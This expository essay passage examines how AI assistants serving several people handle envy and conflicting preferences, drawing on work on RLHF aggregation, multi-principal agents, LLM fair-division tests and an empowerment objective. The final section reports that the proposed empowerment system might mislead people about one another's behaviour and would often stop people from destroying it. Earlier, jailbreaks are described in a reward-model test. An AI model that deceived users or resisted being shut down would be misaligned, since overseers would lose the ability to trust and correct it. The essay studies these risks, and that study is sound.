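Suppose the robot counts the arm each person chose most often as their vote, and then pulls the arm with the most votes. To cast a false vote, Ana must avoid her true favourite for at least about half of her turns. If her favourite is worth 0.6 and the next best 0.4, she loses at least 0.2 with each false choice, while the most she could gain from the robot's final choice is 0.6. With seven turns, she would lose more by voting falsely than she could gain. Fickinger and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough turns, honest voting is everyone's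 best strategy, even when there are more than two outcomes and nobody is a dictator.

The required number of turns applies only if the robot acts once. If the assistant instead uses the chosen plan for 250 working days, Ana could gain up to 150 from a false vote, and deterring her would take more than 1,500 turns of her own. In a simulation in the second paper, two people taught a robot to move around a grid, and the strategic person had a reason to be honest only when her own demonstration mattered to her more than 100 times as much as what the robot did.

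Honest votes may still lead to a poor choice. Suppose three plans are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Ana and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Ben. The middle plan has the highest total, 0.8, but Ana and Ben always vote for their favourites, so the robot never learns that both like the middle plan fairly well. Finding the favourite is enough when the robot serves one person, but when it serves several, the welfare lost this way can keep growing for as long as it acts.

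The papers' remedy is to let each person have a given plan only once. Ana takes her favourite first, then her second choice, and so on, which reveals her whole ranking. The robot may stop at any time, so she can't gain by waiting if she prefers good things sooner. A plan gets more points the earlier someone picks it, and the robot chooses a plan at random, with probability proportional to its points. For $M$ plans, the best possible welfare is at most on the order of $\sqrt{M \log M}$ times what this procedure achieves on average. This guarantee is weak, but it holds for any set of preferences.

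None of this separates Ana's envy from what she wants for herself. Each arm in the bandit setting is a whole plan, including Ben's part, so if Ana's $e$ is 0.5, she will honestly and repeatedly choose X. An assistant meant to count only each person's own benefits should therefore run trials in which only one person's part changes.

Such trials can also discourage exaggeration. For X to win under that rule, Ana had to claim that its hours were worth over four units more to her than Y's. The assistant could offer her a one-week trial in which she chooses between X's hours and Y's hours plus extras worth four units a month, with Ben's hours unchanged. To stay consistent with her claim, she must turn down a plan worth 11 units a month and take one worth 6. She would lose 1.25 units over the week (a quarter of the monthly difference of 5), but getting X instead of Y for the whole month would gain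 her only 1, so she does better by telling the truth.

The same method could test a claim about envy. If Ana's $e$ were really 1.3, she would be willing to give up 1.2 units of her own to take one away from Ben. If her true $e$ were 0.5, she would lose 0.7 on each such trade and would soon stop making the claim. But the assistant would be running a money-burning experiment with Ben's hours, and he would lose some of them if Ana's claim were true.

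## How do AI systems that serve several people treat such preferences?

Few AI systems learn what people want from trials like these. Developers usually show people two of a language model's answers at a time and ask which is better. They train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers so that the scores predict people's choices, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Tan and colleagues point out that researchers designed it for one person's feedback, but that developers almost always apply it to comparisons from many people.

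The reward model usually assumes that the probability of someone choosing answer $a$ over answer $b$ is

$$\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

where $u$ is the score (and this $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, not Ana's envy). An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73 percent of the time. Each answer has only one score, whoever judged it, so a disagreement between Ana and Ben looks the same as a single person being inconsistent.

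### Pooling works like a vote

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data, such as who is judging. The paper proves that, with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, the learned scores rank options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer an option to the alternatives. This gives the same ranking as a voting rule in which each voter gives more points to options they rank higher.

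Suppose an assistant learns from Ana's and Ben's comparisons of three plans: X, Y and a new plan Z that gives Ana 7 and Ben 6. In the table, a plan's Borda count is its average result against the other two, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Plan | Ana's and Ben's benefits | Borda count if Ana is self-regarding | Borda count if her $e$ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6, 6 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Y | 7, 10 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
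| Z | 7, 6 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

Ana's envy makes Z the winner, although Z gives her no more than Y does and gives Ben four units less. The winner changes once her $e$ exceeds 0.25, because she then ranks Y last. Z would beat Y on the sum of full utilities only if her $e$ exceeded 1. The Borda winner changes at a lower $e$ because the Borda count uses only the order of each person's preferences, so Ana's slight preference for X over Y counts as much as Ben's strong preference for Y.

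The same thing can happen without envy. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that reading about the grants lowers the utility of each of 80 richer students by 1 unit and raises that of each of 20 poorer students by 30 units. Mentioning the grants then raises total utility by 520 units, but 80 percent of the comparisons favor answers that omit them, so training teaches the chatbot to leave them out.

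Ignoring intensity also has the advantage that extreme spite gives Ana no more influence than moderate spite, because she ranks the three plans in the same order whether her $e$ is 0.5 or 50. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They also show that, under some technical conditions, pooling gives the same ranking as average utility if people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every option. Envy breaks this condition because it lowers Ana's utility more under Y than under X or Z. More comparisons wouldn't help, since no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. The assistant would have to ask how much Ana minds.

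People can also manipulate the result by misreporting their preferences. If Ana's $e$ is only 0.2, her true ranking is Z first, Y second and X last, and Y wins if she reports it. If she ranks Y last instead, Z wins and her utility rises from 5 to 5.8.

Vincent Conitzer and co-authors proposed in 2024 that social choice theory should guide how developers combine conflicting feedback. A different voting rule might be harder to manipulate or protect a minority better. But any voting rule takes the rankings as given, whatever the motives behind them.

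### Personal wishes and judgements in the same data

The question people answer may also differ from the one developers need answered. In an example from Tan and colleagues, developers ask users whether they would personally enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The answers are good evidence of what users would enjoy, but they don't take the writers into account. If the developers want to know whether the model should produce such stories, they need people's all-things-considered preferences, and these answers are closer to welfare preferences.

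Raters' answers often don't express their own preferences. Developers may ask which response is more helpful or less harmful, and a rater can judge a response helpful without having any use for it herself. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and honesty and the other half by harmlessness, but a reward model trained on all of them doesn't learn which criterion a rater used.

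Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. They measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often its scores matched people's judgments of which of two answers to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
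|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious version | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, and ranks answers by the low end of the range. If an answer is helpful but harmful, the two groups of comparisons conflict, so its range is wide and its low end is poor.

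This would work badly for the office, though it seems a sensible way to avoid harmful answers. When $e$ is 0.5, Ana's and Ben's utilities are 3 and 6 under X, 2 and 10 under Y, and 4 and 6 under Z. A cautious assistant would reject Y because it has the widest range and includes the lowest utility. Like the lowest-utility rule, this method lets whoever is most displeased veto an option.

### Agreed norms instead of pooled preferences

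Tan and colleagues want AI developers to stop treating people's combined preferences as the target. They see preferences as evidence of people's values and of the standards that suit a system's role, such as that of an assistant, and they think the people affected should negotiate these standards. They argue that RLHF already works partly this way, because raters who judge harmlessness are applying a standard rather than reporting what they want for themselves.

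They also doubt that anyone could or would build a system that maximises everyone's combined preferences. The calculations would be intractable, and developers have commercial and political reasons to favour some people over others. People would also have to agree on how to compare one person's gains with another's. They consider equations like those for Ana's and Ben's interdependent utilities only a partial solution, because the equations treat people's concern for one another as given and don't assess whether the social influences behind it are appropriate.

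In the office, colleagues could agree that everyone takes a turn at the early shift and that parents of young children choose their holidays first. Norms like these require much less information than a table of caring coefficients, and nobody has to admit to envy.

But envy also affects how people negotiate. If the office currently uses X and any change needs everyone's consent, Ana will refuse Y when her $e$ is 0.5. Tan and colleagues mention one view on which a fair agreement must leave everyone better off than a fair starting point. If X is that starting point, Y passes this test when we count only Ana's own benefit but fails when we count her full utility. They also mention a more demanding view, which requires terms that nobody can *reasonably* reject. Spite is presumably not a reasonable ground for rejecting Y, but Ben's taking credit for Cara's work might be. The assistant still has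 to distinguish between motives on this view, but Ana must give a reason that Ben can answer.

If people can't agree, Tan and colleagues suggest using norms that they *would* agree to, or letting each person use a separate system when its effects on others are small. A separate assistant for Ana doesn't help, because the rota is shared. Using norms that people would agree to would help, but, as with Prude and Lewd, the assistant would be treating its own inference about what they would accept as their consent.

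Defenders of aggregation have the strong reply that using norms also means weighing people against each other, only less openly. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, if the agent may also choose between policies by lottery. A norm that leads to X when Ana's $e$ is 0.5 has the same effect as giving her utility at least four times the weight of Ben's.

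If no set of weights fits the assistant's decisions as a whole, different decisions could have left someone better off and no one worse off. Suppose one norm gives Ana 1 unit and takes 3 from Ben, and another gives Ben 1 unit and takes 3 from Ana. Each decision is efficient on its own, but together they leave both people 2 units worse off. A defender of aggregation can therefore welcome norms as a practical method and still judge them by the total benefit they produce. Tan and colleagues themselves distinguish a decision procedure from the standard used to judge it.

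They would reject one premise of this argument, because they doubt that people's preferences are complete enough to be represented by a single utility function. That doubt is more serious for the preferences of all humanity than for a choice between three rotas. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that efficient norms imply some weights. It doesn't show that we should choose the weights first, or whether they should apply to own benefits or to full utilities. In a small office, colleagues could agree on norms and let the assistant add up each person's own benefits to check that the norms don't waste much.

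### What developers' rules imply

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are also norms for assistants, although the companies have the final say over them. In the versions of both published by early 2026, an instruction's authority depends on who gives it. Broadly, the company sets limits, businesses that build on the model can customise it within those limits, and users can adjust it within what the business allows. Under both, the model should also consider harm to people outside the conversation.

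This order helps if Ana disagrees with her employer, who set up the assistant, but not if she disagrees with Ben and both are ordinary users. The employer could resolve their disagreement by giving one of them authority over the rota.

Under these rules, how the assistant should treat Ana's envy depends on her request. If she asks it to invent a complaint about Ben, it should refuse, since that would be dishonest and would harm him. If she asks for help making an honest case for X, it can help her as it would help anyone with a persuasive email. But if she asks the shared assistant to choose X because Ben would gain too much from Y, the rules don't determine how much her wish should count. Like the harm principle, they allow either plan when Ben keeps what he already has.

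In Tan and colleagues' ideal, a good assistant might try to talk a person out of harming someone in anger, and it might refuse to do the harm itself. This approach suits a moment of anger better than a lasting preference about relative standing.

### Formal models with several principals

Researchers have also built mathematical models of agents with several principals. These usually allow interdependent preferences without examining them. Critch and Russell define each principal's utility over the whole history of the world, so Ana's utility can depend on Ben's hours, as it can in multi-principal assistance games. But their paper is about principals with different beliefs, and nobody in its main example cares what anyone else gets.

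In that example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each expects a value of 27, so both prefer this bet to an equal split. More generally, Critch and Russell show that a Pareto-optimal agent gives more weight over time to the principals whose beliefs best predict what it observes.

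The theorem still holds if Alice and Bob care about each other, but they may no longer want to bet. Suppose each puts a coefficient of $c$ on the other's benefit. An equal split is then worth $20 + 20c$ to each of them, and the bet is worth $27 + 3c$, because each expects the other to lose. They prefer to share once $c$ exceeds about 0.41. If they envy each other, the bet becomes even more attractive, because each is confident that the other will get no cake. An assistant that settles disagreements by betting may therefore appeal most to people who envy each other.

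*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies the case where each person has a separate agent. In its example, two self-driving cars each choose between a route worth 6 and a route worth 2, and lose some of that value to congestion if they choose the same one. The best achievable average is 4, when the cars take different routes. The average would be 6 if both could have their favourite outcome at once, and the gap between 4 and 6 reflects how far the players' interests conflict.

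Utilities in this model depend on what all the agents do, so they can include envy, but the only interaction in the example is congestion. If the cars' payoffs are also the passengers' benefits and each passenger has an $e$ of 0.5, the best achievable average falls to 2 and the average of their favourite outcomes falls to 5. The gap grows from 2 to 3, but we can't tell from its size whether the cause is a narrow road or resentful passengers. The paper counts an agent as perfectly aligned with its principal if both have the same preferences, so a perfectly aligned agent for a spiteful passenger would be spiteful too. The paper measures welfare as the plain average of utilities, without filtering them.

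### How language models divide things

An office could also describe the situation to a language model and ask it for a fair division. Hosseini and Khanna (2025) tested this in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, using ten problems from a questionnaire by Herreiner and Puppe. They asked four models for the fairest division 100 times per problem and compared the answers with people's.

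One problem has three people, three items and 5 units of money:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the item with their own number, their benefits are 45, 40 and 45. If the money then goes to person 2, everyone has 45, but person 3 would rather have item 1. If the money goes to person 3 instead, nobody prefers another person's share, but the benefits are 45, 40 and 50. The highest possible total benefit, 140, requires giving person 3 two items and leaving person 1 with at most the money.

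Of the human respondents, 55.1 percent chose the equal division and 12.7 percent the envy-free one. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed the equal division in 8 percent of its answers and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2 percent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3 70b never proposed it. Gemini proposed the envy-free division in 4 percent of its answers, and the other models never did.

The difference between people and models holds across all ten problems. The table shows which kind of division each proposed most often.

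| | Most common kind of division | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | Exactly equal benefits | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | Pareto optimal, with no other property | 20.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Pareto optimal, with no other property | 14.9% |
| Llama 3 70b | Highest total benefit | 30.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Envy-free, with no other property | 19% |

The models often proposed envy-free divisions in the other problems, and Claude did so more often than people (51.1 versus 43.8 percent). The models almost never proposed equal benefits unless the division was also envy-free.

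This may be partly because the models calculate poorly. According to their own explanations, they handed out items one at a time to people who valued them highly, which tends to produce a high total and sometimes an envy-free division. When Hosseini and Khanna said in the prompt that they cared about minimising inequality, GPT-4o succeeded in only about 17 percent of its answers, and the other models did worse. When GPT-4o and Claude only had to pick from a short list, they usually chose equal benefits, in more than 80 percent of cases for some problems. Gemini and Llama still did so less than 2 percent of the time, so poor calculation can't fully explain their choices.

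These models are now old, and newer ones calculate much better. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) included the more recent GPT-5.6-Terra but studied a different question. Each model played one of four pirates sharing ten items and had to say whether its share was acceptable or whether it wanted to swap with another pirate. The models answered the same questions as 150 people in an earlier study.

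The models' answers matched those of individual people 55 to 67 percent of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra matched 61 percent, less than the much smaller Phi-4-14B. The models were more likely than people to call an envy-free share fair, but less likely to call a share fair if it met only a weaker standard such as EF1. They accepted swaps that helped someone and hurt no one far more often than people did, but they almost never accepted a swap that made them worse off to help someone else, which people sometimes did.

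That last result matters if a model negotiates on Ana's behalf. Suppose she has a caring coefficient of 0.5 and could give up 1 unit so that Ben gains 5. She would agree, but a model that behaves as in the experiment would refuse for her. Training on the human answers didn't solve this problem in general, because the models mostly learned to copy the most common answer. Han and colleagues suspect that the available datasets are too small.

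Neither study's instructions stated that anyone cared about another person's share. Each person's values cover only their own items, so the self-sufficiency assumption is built into the test. Some of Han and colleagues' questions come closer by revealing how much the other pirates value their shares, which lets a model compare its own satisfaction with theirs. But none of the results show what a model would do if Ana told it that she minds Ben having more.

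### Giving people options instead of what they want

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham avoid the problem by proposing an AI system that never tries to learn which goals people actually have. The system, described in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) and, with a revised theory, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. A goal is a set of states of the world that a person might want.

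For each possible goal $g$, the system estimates $C_g$, roughly the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ is greater than 1, and 2 is a natural choice. Someone who can choose between $k$ certain outcomes has $\log_2 k$ bits, so two options give 1 bit and four give 2. The exponent rewards reliability. If a person chooses between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, the sum is $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$, which gives 0 bits.

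The system then combines everyone's power into

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $\xi$ is a positive number that controls how much it dislikes inequality. (The full objective also covers future power and uncertainty.) When $\xi$ is 1 and everyone's options are certain, the sum is just one divided by each person's number of options, added up over people.

Suppose X lets Ana and Ben each choose from 6 schedules, while Y lets Ana choose from 7 and Ben from 10. The sum is $1/6 + 1/6 = 0.33$ under X and $1/7 + 1/10 = 0.24$ under Y. A smaller sum means more power, so Y is better, at 2.04 bits compared with 1.58 for X. Ana's envy has no effect on this result. If the system has a fixed amount of money to divide, Heitzig and Potham expect it to prefer equal shares under most assumptions about how money translates into power.

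The system also allows for generosity, since being able to give her schedule to Ben adds to Ana's power. The ability to make Ben's life worse would also add to her power. But Heitzig and Potham argue that the system would tend to avoid giving her the means to harm others, because its objective penalizes inequality and so gives Ben's loss heavy weight.

How well this protects Ben depends on $\xi$ and on the size of the group. They prove that if one person's options fall from two to one, no gain to $k$ others who start with two options can make up for it if $k$ is at most $2^\xi - 1$. A $\xi$ of 1 therefore protects Ben from Ana but not from two colleagues together. In the office of eleven, if his ten colleagues go from two options to four while he goes from two to one, the sum falls from 5.5 to 3.5, so the system approves the change. To ensure that no gain to all ten could outweigh his loss,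 $\xi$ would have to be at least about 3.5. A majority can therefore still outweigh a minority unless the designers set $\xi$ high enough.

The designers must also decide what counts as a separate goal. If the system treats start times five minutes apart as different goals, it could "empower" Ben by offering him ten almost identical shifts, while Ana gets only two very different ones. The system also has no information about Ben's preferences, so it counts a morning shift as much as an evening one even though he hates mornings. Ignoring what people want prevents them from manipulating the assistant with false reports of envy, but it also limits what the assistant can learn from honest requests.

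Heitzig and Potham acknowledge other side effects. The system might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour if that helps them achieve their goals. In a coordination problem, for example, it might mislead Ana about what Ben is going to do, even though it does not consider how she feels about him. It would also often prevent people from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help.

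Heitzig and Potham have tested the idea in a small simulation with one robot and one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way without knowing where the person wanted to go. Because the simulation included only one person, it couldn't show how the system would divide power between several people. They call for experiments with real people in larger settings and for independent attempts to find flaws in the approach.
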